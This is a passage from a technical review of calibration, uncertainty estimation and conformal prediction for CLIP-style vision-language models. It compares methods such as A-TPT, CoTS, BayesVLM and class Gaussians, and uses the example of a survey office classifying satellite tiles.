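None of the 15 datasets is medical, and medical models can be poorly calibrated before any adaptation. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that on one set of chest X-rays, MedCLIP was right 79% of the time with a mean confidence of 50%. On another, BioMedCLIP was right 50% of the time with a mean confidence of 79%. Six of the ten combinations of model and dataset were overconfident and four were underconfident. Restoring the original entropy after adaptation would also bring back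 much of this miscalibration.

The correction may also affect error detection, because giving each image its own temperature can improve or worsen the ranking of images by confidence. In Lin and colleagues' tests on EuroSAT, zero-shot softmax confidence was a weak guide to errors, and a correction that depends on the zero-shot prediction may have the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues report accuracy, ECE and log loss, which don't directly measure how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors.

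### Changing the prompt or the temperature

Several methods are designed to keep the model calibrated while the prompt is changing. Ahamed and colleagues noticed that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different calibration errors, and that the error was lower when the embeddings of the label texts were far apart. A-TPT therefore adds a second goal to TPT, which is to increase the average angle between each label's embedding and its nearest neighbor among the other labels.

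Ahamed and colleagues report that A-TPT had an average ECE of 2.6% on eleven datasets, against 11.6% for TPT, with almost the same accuracy. It isn't obvious why moving the label texts apart lowers confidence. An image's cosines with two label texts can differ by no more than the distance between those texts, so moving them apart should, if anything, allow larger differences, and so higher confidence.

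In *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), Liang, Liang and colleagues reran A-TPT and got less favourable results. They also proposed a correction, CoTS. Their first idea was to keep TPT's label but report the unadapted model's highest probability. This lowered the ECE considerably, but the probability may belong to a different label. CoTS instead uses about six altered copies of each image to find a temperature that brings the adapted model's confidence on the copies close to the original model's. It then applies that temperature to the image itself. An extended version, E-CoTS, also averages the predictions over the copies.

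| Method | Accuracy, four ImageNet variants (%) | ECE (%) | Accuracy, eleven datasets (%) | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.2 | 5.0 | 64.0 | 4.3 |
| TPT | 60.7 | 11.9 | 65.2 | 11.3 |
| TPT with range matched | 60.7 | 11.0 | 65.2 | 9.9 |
| A-TPT | 58.2 | 4.3 | 64.1 | 4.3 |
| CoTS | 60.7 | 5.3 | 65.2 | 4.3 |
| E-CoTS | 63.0 | 5.4 | 65.2 | 4.3 |

On the eleven datasets, A-TPT barely improved on the unadapted model. It kept only 0.2 points of TPT's 1.2-point accuracy gain, and its ECE matched zero-shot CLIP's. On the ImageNet variants, it kept 1.0 point of TPT's 3.5-point gain. CoTS keeps all of TPT's accuracy because it changes only the temperature, but like the entropy correction, it relies on the original confidence being right.

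The starting prompt also matters. In *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) prepare it in advance, without labels, in a region where small changes to the prompt barely affect the loss. They report that this alone improves accuracy and calibration.

A user with a few labels per class can include calibration in the training itself. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* proposes CalibPrompt, which learns a prompt from eight labelled images per class and adds two penalties to the usual loss. One penalizes differences between the model's average probability for each class and that class's share of the training labels, after slight smoothing. The other penalizes label texts with similar embeddings.

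Ordinary prompt learning averaged 78.8% accuracy and 11.1% ECE across two tissue-slide models and three datasets. With the first penalty, accuracy rose to 81.3% and ECE fell to 6.8%. Combining this penalty with label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct label, gave the lowest ECE, 1.9%, and an accuracy of 79.5%.

Some individual drops in accuracy were much larger than these averages. On PanNuke, a set of tissue images, adding the first penalty to label smoothing cut the ECE of one model, PLIP, from 16.0% to 2.4% but lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 59.5%. For BioMedCLIP on covid X-rays, adding both penalties to ordinary prompt learning lowered the ECE from 6.6% to 4.0% and accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9%. MedCLIP's ECE on the same X-rays stayed between 27% and 29% with all 14 training variants, and its accuracy hardly changed, so the learned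 prompts probably had little effect on MedCLIP.

### A procedure for the office

Before adapting the model, the office should save its logits for every tile. The entropy correction and range matching both require them, and the office can use them to go back to the original model if adaptation doesn't help.

A team adapting a model should decide how to divide its labels between training and testing. With 100 labels, training on eight tiles for each of ten classes would leave only 20 to test on. A test-time method is usually easier to justify because it leaves all 100 for testing.

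After adaptation, the office can compare the model's old and new predictions without any labels by counting the tiles whose predicted class changed and averaging the rise in confidence on the rest. If 80% of tiles keep their predicted class and their average confidence rises by 12 points, accuracy on those tiles hasn't changed, so it can't justify the rise. The higher confidence could still be correcting earlier underconfidence, but the office would need labels to check that.

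Any gain in accuracy must come from the other 20% of tiles, whose labels changed, so the surveyor should label a random sample of these. Suppose that among 40 of them the adapted model is right on 22, the original on 8 and neither on 10. Adaptation has then raised overall accuracy by about (22 − 8)/40 × 20%, or 7 points. If the two models were equally accurate, a difference this large would arise less than 2% of the time. A random sample of 40 from the whole map would include only about eight tiles with changed labels, so it would measure the gain less precisely. But the office still needs a random sample of the whole map to check calibration.

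If the gain is negligible, the office should keep the original model. Otherwise, it can restore the adapted model's entropy and compare the original, adapted and corrected models on the random sample. Log loss is again the best measure for a small sample. The comparison should include the uncorrected adapted model because of cases like TDA on EuroSAT. With a few hundred labels, the office can add a fourth candidate, the adapted model with a temperature fitted on some of the labelled tiles and tested on the rest.

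The office should then repeat its earlier calibration checks on the version it has chosen, including whether right answers still rank above wrong ones. Methods that learn from a stream of images need repeated checks because their answers depend on the tiles that came before. Huang and colleagues found that continuously updating the model's parameters could make it collapse unless it was periodically reset. For a fixed map, the office can avoid some of these problems by adapting the model on one batch of tiles, freezing it, and testing the exact version that will label the rest.

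## Estimating the model's own uncertainty

All the corrections so far use only the logits, so if a tile of plastic greenhouses and a tile with a river along a forest have the same logits, they get the same confidence. Telling them apart requires other information. Baumann and colleagues estimate how firmly the training data determined the model's weights for an image like the new one. Lin and colleagues compare the new image with known images of the class the model predicted.

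### A range of plausible weights

CLIP's image encoder ends with a matrix $P$, which turns the network's internal features $f$ into the embedding $z=Pf$. The text encoder ends with a similar matrix. Training gives each entry of these matrices a single value, although slightly different values would have fitted the training pairs almost as well. BayesVLM (Baumann et al., ICLR 2026) estimates how much the entries could have varied and how that variation affects the model's confidence. It needs no retraining and no labels from the target distribution.

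The method is based on the Laplace approximation, which is easiest to see with a single weight. Training leaves the weight at the bottom of a valley in the loss. In a flatter valley (one with lower curvature), the weight can move further before the fit gets much worse, so a wider range of values is plausible. The Laplace approximation describes this range by a Gaussian (a bell curve) centered on the trained value, with variance $1/(\text{curvature}+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the mild penalty on large weights used in training. With $\lambda=1$, a curvature of 99 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 3 gives 0.5.

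The projection matrix has hundreds of thousands of entries, so a full table of how each pair of them varies together would have tens of billions of numbers. Baumann and colleagues approximate it with two small matrices. $A$ adds up the features of the training images and records which directions they covered. $B$ records how sensitive the training loss is to each coordinate of the embedding. After scaling and the addition of the $\lambda$ term (marked by a tilde), the embedding of a new image becomes a Gaussian instead of a point:

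$$z\sim\mathcal{N}\big(Pf,\;(f^\top\tilde A^{-1}f)\,\tilde B^{-1}\big)$$

The factor $f^\top\tilde A^{-1}f$ makes the variance depend on the image. Suppose there are two features, and the training images covered the first ten times as strongly as the second, so that $\tilde A$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor is then 0.1 for a tile with features (1, 0) and 1 for a tile with features (0, 1). The second tile's embedding has ten times the variance because its features point in a direction that was rare in training.

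The standard Laplace approximation assumes that each training example contributes to the loss independently, but CLIP's loss compares every pair with the rest of its batch. Baumann and colleagues therefore hold the text embeddings fixed while they work out the uncertainty of the image matrix, and vice versa. This ignores how the two matrices could vary together. They estimate that the omitted terms are a little over a third of the size of the terms they keep, which they consider moderate.

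### From the embedding to the confidence

Once the embeddings are uncertain, so is the cosine between them. Let the image embedding have means $\mu_i$ and variances $\sigma_i^2$ in its coordinates, and let the text embedding have means $\nu_i$ and variances $\rho_i^2$. BayesVLM approximates the mean and variance of the cosine by

$$m=\frac{\sum_i\mu_i\nu_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(\nu_i^2+\rho_i^2)}}$$

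$$v=\frac{\sum_i\big[\sigma_i^2(\nu_i^2+\rho_i^2)+\rho_i^2\mu_i^2\big]}{\sum_i(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2)\,\sum_i(\nu_i^2+\rho_i^2)}$$

An image with mean embedding (1, 0) and a text with embedding (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.60 when neither is uncertain. If each coordinate of the image has a variance of 0.1 and the text stays exact, the numerator of $m$ is still 0.6, but the image's expected squared length rises from 1 to 1.2, so the expected cosine falls to $0.6/\sqrt{1.2}=0.55$. The cosine's variance is $0.1\times(0.36+0.64)/1.2=0.083$, a standard deviation of 0.29.

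The last step turns these two numbers into probabilities. With CLIP's scale $s$, the logit of label $k$ becomes

$$\frac{s\,m_k}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}s^2v_k}}$$

and the usual softmax follows. The denominator acts as a temperature that the model works out separately for each image. The invented pasture tile had cosines of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.22 and a confidence of 72%. If these are the expected cosines and each has a standard deviation of 0.02, the temperature is 1.6 and the confidence in pasture is 62%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 49%. So a familiar and an unfamiliar tile can now have the same cosines and different confidences. (The standard deviation of 0.29 in the two-dimensional example is much too large for a real model. It would give a temperature of 18.)

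The labels also have slightly different variances, so the method can occasionally change the predicted label. Accuracy moved by less than 0.3 points on six of the seven datasets that Baumann and colleagues used with CLIP ViT-B/32, and rose from 59.8% to 61.4% on the seventh, a dataset of human actions.

### How well BayesVLM is calibrated

On ImageNet-R, BayesVLM cut the ECE of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 5.20% to 1.78%. It also reduced the ECE on the other six datasets. The results were weaker for a larger CLIP and for SigLIP. The table gives the ECE in percent.

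| Model | ImageNet-R, plain | ImageNet-R, BayesVLM | Mean of seven datasets, plain | Mean of seven datasets, BayesVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 5.20 | 1.78 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 2.13 | 2.15 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| SigLIP B/16 | 1.36 | 2.79 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

For the larger CLIP, the gain on ImageNet-R disappeared, although the average ECE still fell by half. For SigLIP, ECE rose on four of the seven datasets, and most of the small improvement in the average came from the human-action dataset and a scene dataset. In all three cases, BayesVLM had a lower average than a temperature taken from ImageNet (3.8%, 3.1% and 4.8%).

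BayesVLM has limits under harder shifts. On ImageNet's sketches, it reduced the ECE of CLIP ViT-B/32 from 16% to 8%, better than the borrowed temperature's 13%. On ImageNet-A, it reduced the ECE from 33% to 23%, but the borrowed temperature reduced it to 18%. The model was right on only 27% of the ImageNet-A pictures, so if it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence with BayesVLM was still about 50%. The remaining error of 23 points seems to be a sign that the method underestimates epistemic uncertainty, although Baumann and colleagues see no such sign in these results.

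The method adds 0.1% to the arithmetic for each image and less than 5% to the running time. In the same comparison, the test-time augmentation method, which classifies many altered copies of each image, multiplies the arithmetic by almost 80. The matrices $A$ and $B$ need to be computed only once. Baumann and colleagues estimated them from about 328,000 image-text pairs in CLIP's training data and have published their estimates for several models.

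If a model's training data is secret, other image-text pairs have to replace it. When Baumann and colleagues replaced the original training pairs of CLIP ViT-B/32 with pairs from CC12M, a different web collection, the average ECE stayed at 2.3%. Turning the substitute images grey also made little difference, but heavy blurring raised the ECE on ImageNet-R from 1.7% to 12.2%. The substitute images evidently need recognisable content but don't have to match the original style.

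One BayesVLM setting, the pseudo-data count, does need labels. It multiplies the contribution of the 328,000 pairs, because they represent a far larger training set. A higher count means smaller variances and higher confidence. Baumann and colleagues chose it by trying a range of values on about 1,100 labelled ImageNet photographs, much as one would fit a temperature. They describe the method as robust to this choice. That is true of accuracy, but the ECE is more sensitive, and on CIFAR-100 it rose from 2.6% to 5.3% as the count went from 1 to 9.

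A deeper limit is that BayesVLM models uncertainty only in the last matrices and treats the encoders before them as deterministic. Suppose the encoder gives plastic greenhouses the same features as warehouse roofs, which were common in training. The greenhouse tile then lies in a direction that the training data covers well, so BayesVLM assigns it a small variance. BayesVLM can therefore detect an unfamiliar object only if the encoder gives it unfamiliar features.

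### Is this epistemic uncertainty?

Researchers disagree about what BayesVLM measures. Baumann and colleagues present it as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (Ju, Nautiyal and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the methods that capture only aleatoric uncertainty and therefore leaves it out of the experiments.

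Classifying BayesVLM as a method for aleatoric uncertainty conflicts with Ju and colleagues' own definitions. They define epistemic uncertainty as the total variance of an embedding when the weights vary over all values that fit the training data. BayesVLM approximates this variance for the last weight matrix only. The classification may stem from the fact that BayesVLM produces a Gaussian around each embedding, as methods for aleatoric uncertainty do. But this Gaussian comes from uncertainty about the weights and would narrow with more training data, so it seems fairest to say that BayesVLM estimates epistemic uncertainty for the last layer only.

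### Testing the estimate by choosing what to label

If BayesVLM's variance shows where the model's training has left gaps, it should also show which new labels would improve the model most. Choosing images to label in this way is called active learning, and it is a useful test of the variance because the resulting accuracy can be measured. Baumann and colleagues used two scores from earlier work, both computed by sampling many plausible sets of weights and comparing their predictions.

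BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) measures how much the label of an image would be expected to reveal about the weights $\theta$. With $H$ for entropy, it is

$$\mathrm{BALD}(x)=H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y\mid x,\theta)]\big)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\theta))\big]$$

On the tile with the river and the forest, every plausible version of the model might give 50% to each label. The average prediction and each individual prediction then both have an entropy of 0.69, so BALD is zero. On the greenhouse tile, half of the versions might give 99% to annual crop and the other half 99% to industrial buildings. The average prediction still has an entropy of 0.69, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so BALD is 0.64. The two tiles are equally worth labelling by plain entropy, but the greenhouse tile is the better choice by BALD.

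A label can reveal a lot about the weights and still be useless for the job. If the archive contains a few pictures of glaciers and the office's territory has none, BALD may send the surveyor to the glaciers. EPIG (expected predictive information gain) measures instead how much the label $y$ of a candidate would be expected to reveal about the labels $y^*$ of the target images $x^*$:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x^*}\left[\sum_{y,\,y^*}p(y,y^*\mid x,x^*)\log\frac{p(y,y^*\mid x,x^*)}{p(y\mid x)\,p(y^*\mid x^*)}\right]$$

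Suppose the versions of the model that assign 99% probability to annual crop on the candidate do the same on a target tile, and the others assign 99% to industrial buildings on both. Learning the candidate's label would then nearly settle the target tile's label, so the target tile contributes 0.60 to the score. If the model's uncertainty about one tile is unrelated to its uncertainty about the other, the contribution is zero.

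The experiments used OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in several styles, and ImageNet's renditions and sketches. Each test targeted one of five styles: art, clip art and product pictures from OfficeHome, and the two ImageNet variants. The researchers picked a limited number of images from a pool that mixed all the collection's styles, used the images' labels to retrain CLIP's or SigLIP's projection layer, and measured accuracy and log loss on the target style.

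Both scores did better than choosing pool images at random or by highest entropy. This comparison slightly favours the two scores because they also steer the choice towards the target. EPIG does so by design. For BALD, the researchers scored the target images and then picked the pool image most similar to each of the most uncertain ones. When they also steered entropy selection towards the target, it matched BALD and EPIG in accuracy on two of the five styles, product pictures and sketches. EPIG still had the lower log loss, so the retrained model was less confident in its errors. Baumann and colleagues plot these results as curves and don't give numbers for the size of the gains.

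In the same study, a large CLIP model adapted to EuroSAT with 200 labels chosen by EPIG made far fewer confident errors than ordinary CLIP adapted with 200 labels chosen by entropy. Both the model and the way of choosing labels differed, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from how the labels were chosen.

The tests suggest that the variance contains information about what the model doesn't know, since choosing by noise would do no better than choosing at random. However, the researchers used a separate labelled validation set from each target style to tune EPIG's settings and decide when to stop training. An office with only 200 labels would have to take that set out of the 200. It would also need a random sample for checking calibration, because the tiles that BALD and EPIG select are deliberately untypical.

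### A Gaussian for each class

Lin and colleagues estimate uncertainty using labelled example images, without changing the model's weights. They reason that a misclassified tile usually looks unlike the images in its predicted class, even when it matches the class's label text well. Comparing images only with images also avoids the modality gap.

In preparation, CLIP turns every labelled image into an embedding. Principal component analysis then reduces each embedding from several hundred numbers to 128, keeping the directions in which the embeddings vary most. Finally, each class is assigned a Gaussian with the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of its reduced embeddings.

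For a new image, CLIP first predicts a label $\hat c$ from the texts as usual. The method then computes how probable the image's reduced embedding $u$ is under each class's Gaussian and turns the results into shares that sum to one:

$$d_{\hat c}=\frac{\mathcal{N}(u\mid\mu_{\hat c},\Sigma_{\hat c})}{\sum_c\mathcal{N}(u\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c)}$$

The confidence in the prediction is the average of $d_{\hat c}$ and the ordinary softmax confidence. CLIP's label stays the same even if the Gaussians favour another class.

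The reduction to 128 numbers matters because CLIP's embeddings vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The Gaussian formula divides by the variance in each direction, so tiny errors in the smallest variances can dominate the result. When Lin and colleagues used the Gaussians without the softmax, the reduction raised the AUROC for error detection from 0.825 to 0.877 on ImageNet and from 0.848 to 0.932 on pictures of food, but slightly lowered it on flowers and textures.

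Even in 128 dimensions, a full covariance matrix has 8,256 separate entries, which ten images can't determine. Lin and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that estimates only the 128 variances and ignores correlations. It was the better choice with fewer than about 400 images per class. On ImageNet, ten labelled images per class were enough for both versions to beat all the competing methods. That came to 10,000 labels, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. An office classifying ten types of land cover would need 100 labels, provided the result carries over to satellite tiles, which Lin and colleagues did not test.

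### What each method adds to error detection

The table shows how the AUROC for error detection with CLIP ViT-B/32 changed when Lin and colleagues replaced softmax confidence with BayesVLM or their own method. They built the Gaussians from each dataset's full training set.

| Dataset | BayesVLM | Gaussian for each class |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −0.013 | +0.068 |
| Flowers-102 | −0.006 | +0.113 |
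| Food-101 | −0.009 | +0.055 |
| EuroSAT | −0.018 | +0.331 |
| DTD (textures) | −0.032 | +0.142 |

On EuroSAT, the class Gaussians raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.96. With a cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers, the share of wrong answers accepted fell from 88% to 16%. At that cut-off, the office would accept about 45% of its tiles, and roughly 77% of those would have the right label, compared with 36% of all tiles on the map.

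This is the largest improvement in error detection in these experiments, but it needs many labels. With as many labels as EuroSAT has, the office could train an ordinary network instead and get far more tiles right, as Helber and colleagues did. The Gaussians are in effect a classifier too. When the class CLIP predicts has a share close to zero, they give a different class a higher share, and on satellite images their labels are probably right more often than those from CLIP's texts. TrustVLM, the related method that compares images with class averages, does change CLIP's predictions. With a second image encoder, it classified 81% of EuroSAT correctly, compared with 42% for CLIP with the same ViT-B/16 backbone. If the Gaussians' labels differ from CLIP's on most tiles, the office should consider using the Gaussians' labels instead of only flagging CLIP's.

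The example images also have to come from the target. With Gaussians built from ordinary ImageNet photographs, the better of Lin and colleagues' two variants still raised the AUROC over softmax confidence by 0.049 on newly collected photographs and by 0.020 on artificially damaged ones. But on ImageNet-A it did worse than softmax confidence. A hospital that built its Gaussians from an old scanner's images could have the same problem with a new scanner.

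A moderate mismatch in label names was less harmful. When the labels to predict were broader than those of the example images, Lin and colleagues pooled the two or three example classes with the most similar names. This gave an AUROC of 0.773 for the 548 broader labels and 0.706 for the 299 broadest, both higher than the AUROC of softmax confidence.

Although the method uses densities, it has the same weakness as the softmax when the true label is missing from the list, because the shares $d_c$ also sum to one over the listed classes. Lin and colleagues judge from example pictures that their score mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, such as doubtful labels and ambiguous images, with some signs of epistemic uncertainty.

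The score is also not a probability of being right, because small differences add up across 128 dimensions. If each dimension favours one class over another by only 0.1 on the log scale, the total is 12.8, or odds of more than 300,000 to one. The classes' shares therefore tend to be close to 0 or 1, whatever the true odds. The office would have to recalibrate the score on labelled tiles before reading 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right.

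### Why better calibration did not help find errors

Baumann and colleagues found that BayesVLM greatly improved calibration, but Lin and colleagues found that it detected errors slightly less well than plain softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.794 against 0.807 on ImageNet. Both results can be true because BayesVLM lowers confidence where the weights are uncertain. If it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, the ECE falls but the ranking of answers by confidence stays the same.

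Baumann and colleagues' own figures support this reading. Over their seven datasets, CLIP ViT-B/32 had an average log loss of 1.09. BayesVLM and a single borrowed temperature each reduced it to 1.02, although the single temperature hardly changes the ranking. If BayesVLM's separate temperatures had added much information about which answers were right, its log loss should have been clearly lower. For this CLIP model, at least, most of BayesVLM's benefit seems to come from lowering confidence by a suitable amount overall.

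Lin and colleagues' test has weaknesses too. Their version of BayesVLM classified 30% of the textures correctly, against 43% for plain CLIP. On EuroSAT, the figures were 31% and 36%. BayesVLM normally leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so something in the set-up must have differed. The ImageNet comparison is the most reliable because the two accuracies were within a percentage point of each other. The paper also doesn't specify whether it ranked images by BayesVLM's final probabilities or by its variances, which could give different results.

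The comparison between the two methods is uneven because BayesVLM uses no labelled images from the task, while the Gaussians in the table used all of them. BayesVLM is best seen as an alternative to temperature scaling for an office without labels, and there is no good evidence yet that it helps find errors.

### Other ways to make embeddings uncertain

Several other methods represent images or texts by distributions instead of points. PCME++ and ProLIP learn the distributions while training the encoders. ProbVLM keeps the encoders frozen and trains small additional networks to predict a spread around each embedding. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, ProbVLM switches off random parts of these networks and measures how much the output changes. All three did poorly as error detectors in Lin and colleagues' tests. ProbVLM's AUROC was between 0.43 and 0.53 on the five datasets, about the same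 as guessing. ProLIP scored 0.71 on ImageNet. PCME++ reached 0.89 on EuroSAT, but only after training had raised its accuracy there to 99%, so the errors it had to detect were very different. These models were built mainly to handle texts that fit many images, and a wide spread around an ambiguous caption is a poor indicator of whether a label is wrong. Baumann and colleagues' formulas for the cosine did improve PCME++'s calibration, lowering its ECE on all seven datasets, for example from 17.4% to 10.8% on ImageNet-R. ProLIP's ECE fell on four datasets and rose on three.

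*BayesAdapter* applies the Bayesian idea to a model learning from a few labels. It builds on CLAP, an adapter that adjusts the embedding of each label text to fit the labelled images and penalises large departures from the original. Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2024) proved that CLAP finds the single most probable set of adjusted embeddings in a Bayesian model. BayesAdapter instead learns a Gaussian around each embedding and averages the softmax probabilities over random draws from these Gaussians. Over eleven datasets and six sizes of training set, this reduced the ECE of CLIP ViT-B/16 from CLAP's 5.4% to 3.8%, while accuracy fell from 77.0% to 76.4%. The gain over CrossModal, an ordinary adapter, was smaller, as CrossModal had an ECE of 3.9% and an accuracy of 75.9%.

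### Measuring how unusual an image is

Another group of methods directly estimates how common an embedding is. Ju and colleagues' REPVLM learns this from a million image-text pairs from the web, without task labels. It trains a network to move points spread evenly over the sphere on which CLIP's embeddings lie until they are distributed like real embeddings. Running the movement backwards from a new embedding shows how crowded its neighbourhood is. The uncertainty score is high when the image and its predicted label text both lie in sparse regions.

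Ju and colleagues base their justification on two claims, that the model's weights are well determined for common images and that common images have embeddings in crowded regions. They acknowledge that the second claim is an assumption, which nobody has proved for models like CLIP.

They tested the score by discarding the most uncertain images in steps of 10% and measuring accuracy on the rest. On ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet (everyday objects in unusual positions), accuracy rose at every step, regardless of which of three web datasets they used for training. ProbVLM was much less stable. Its results on ObjectNet ranged from good to worse than random, depending on the random seed.

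Ju and colleagues describe this as near-perfect correlation with the model's errors, but their measure shows only that accuracy keeps rising, not by how much. On ImageNet, accuracy was about 73% on the 10% of images that REPVLM rated most certain. Ju and colleagues did not compare REPVLM with softmax confidence. Lin and colleagues tested softmax confidence on ImageNet with another CLIP model of the same size. Accuracy among the images it accepted averaged 87% over all cut-offs, from those that keep almost none of the right answers to those that keep all of them. Accuracy at the strictest cut-offs is normally higher than this average. REPVLM's score therefore appears to be much worse at detecting errors than the softmax confidence that CLIP already provides.

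*GeoFlowVLM* (Nautiyal, Ju and colleagues, 2026) improved on REPVLM by also estimating how often images like the input occur with texts like the predicted label. It therefore gives a high uncertainty score to a familiar image with an implausible label, a case REPVLM could miss. Accuracy on the most certain 10% of images was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher than REPVLM's in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and GeoFlowVLM had the best result in all four tests with shifted images. This comparison, too, leaves out softmax confidence.

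Such scores have a further problem with satellite images. Nautiyal and colleagues point out that their score measures distance from the web pairs used to fit it, since the model's real training data are not available. Almost any satellite tile is unusual among web pictures. Ju and colleagues found that REPVLM separated EuroSAT tiles from ImageNet photographs well, but the office already knows that its images come from a satellite. It needs to know which tiles are unusual among its own, and a density fitted to its unlabelled tiles would be a more natural way to find out, though none of these papers tests that.

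### What the office could try

Without any labels, the office can run BayesVLM with published matrices for its model and compare the resulting confidence with plain CLIP's. A large drop in confidence on some tiles is a reason to look at them first. Once the office has a random sample of labelled tiles, it can compare the log loss of BayesVLM with that of a borrowed temperature. If there is no clear difference, the borrowed temperature is preferable because it is simpler.

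The office can fit class Gaussians once it has around ten labelled tiles per class. It can use its unlabelled tiles to reduce the number of dimensions, since that step needs no labels, and should ignore correlations between dimensions when it fits the Gaussians. Rare classes are the main obstacle. If a type of land cover makes up 1% of the territory, the surveyor would need to label about 1,000 random tiles to find ten examples. The surveyor can search for examples deliberately, but must then keep those tiles out of the random test sample. The office should also train an adapter on the same labelled tiles and compare it with the Gaussians, because an adapter can correct the model's wrong labels as well as change its confidence.

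The office can test whether a new score finds errors better than softmax confidence by computing both AUROCs on the random sample. If 20 of 50 answers are right, an AUROC of 0.63 has a 95% interval from about 0.47 to 0.79. This sample is large enough to detect an improvement to 0.96, like the one Lin and colleagues found on EuroSAT, but not a difference as small as that between 0.794 and 0.807.

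## Returning sets of labels with a coverage guarantee

The methods so far attach a confidence to a single label. Conformal prediction instead returns a set of labels, such as "pasture or annual crop", and limits how often the true label is missing from it. The office chooses the acceptable miss rate $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 10%, the coverage, which is the share of sets that contain the true label, should be at least 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, because a poor model gets larger sets. But it requires labelled tiles that are representative of the new ones, and it applies only to the average over all tiles.

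### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is the usual version for a model that is already trained. The office first gives each labelled tile a score that is high when the model's output fits the true label badly. The simplest score, known as LAC, is one minus the probability of the true label. The office then sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at rank

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

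as the threshold $\hat q$, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new tile $x$, it computes the score $s(x,y)$ of every label $y$ on the list as if that label were true, and returns all the labels that pass:

$$C(x)=\{\,y:\;s(x,y)\le\hat q\,\}$$

With 20 labelled tiles and a 10% miss rate, $k$ is 19, so the threshold is the second-highest score. If that score is 0.93, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 7%. The invented tile with 72% for pasture, 27% for annual crop and 1% for forest gets the set "pasture or annual crop". A tile with 96% for forest gets only "forest".

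The guarantee comes from ranking the new tile's true-label score together with the 20 others. If the 21 tiles are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 21 ranks. It passes if it is among the lowest 19, so the coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove that the coverage is always at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no scores are tied, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

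In practice, exchangeability means that only chance decides which tiles the surveyor labels and which ones the model classifies later. A random sample from the office's territory meets this condition, but EuroSAT tiles or tiles picked near roads do not. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested what happens without exchangeability, using conventional networks trained to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage met the target on new images from the same clinics, but not on images from two other clinics or after a change in class frequencies. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the other two clinics restored coverage. Since no method can guarantee performance on new data without labels or assumptions, the office needs labels from its own territory here too.

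### The cost of few labels

With eight labelled tiles and a 10% miss rate, $k$ is 9, but there are only eight scores, so the set must contain every label to meet the guarantee. The set can be smaller only with at least nine tiles. With exactly nine, the threshold is the highest score.

Even with more labels, the 90% is an average over all the calibration samples that the office might have drawn. A lucky sample gives higher coverage and an unlucky one gives lower coverage on all later tiles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give the exact distribution for independent tiles whose scores have no ties:

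$$\text{coverage}\sim\mathrm{Beta}(k,\;n+1-k)$$

*Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) credits this result to a 2012 paper by Vovk. The standard deviation is about $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)}$. The table applies the distribution to a 90% target.

| Calibration labels | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage (points) | Chance of coverage below 85% |
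|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 9.0 | 23% |
| 20 | 19 | 6.3 | 18% |
| 50 | 46 | 4.1 | 11% |
| 100 | 91 | 3.0 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 901 | 0.9 | under 0.1% |

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail gives the chance that a calibration sample leads to low coverage. The office can reduce that chance by choosing a higher rank. With 100 labels, using the 96th score instead of the 91st gives a 98% chance that coverage is at least 90%, but makes the sets larger. With 20 labels, even the highest score leaves a 12% chance that coverage is below 90%. Reducing that chance to less than 5% takes 29 labels.

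Measuring coverage on a small test set adds more noise. If the office calibrates on 100 tiles and tests the sets on another 50, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about five points, so a result of 84% would not indicate a fault. Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, derived the exact distribution of observed coverage for a finite test batch and used it to suggest calibration sample sizes.

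### Smaller sets with Conf-OT

LAC tends to give the smallest sets. Another common score, APS (adaptive prediction sets), adds up the probabilities of all labels ranked at or above the candidate. For the pasture tile, the APS scores are 0.72, 0.99 and 1.00. APS gives larger sets for ambiguous images. A variant called RAPS penalizes low-ranked labels to keep the sets smaller.

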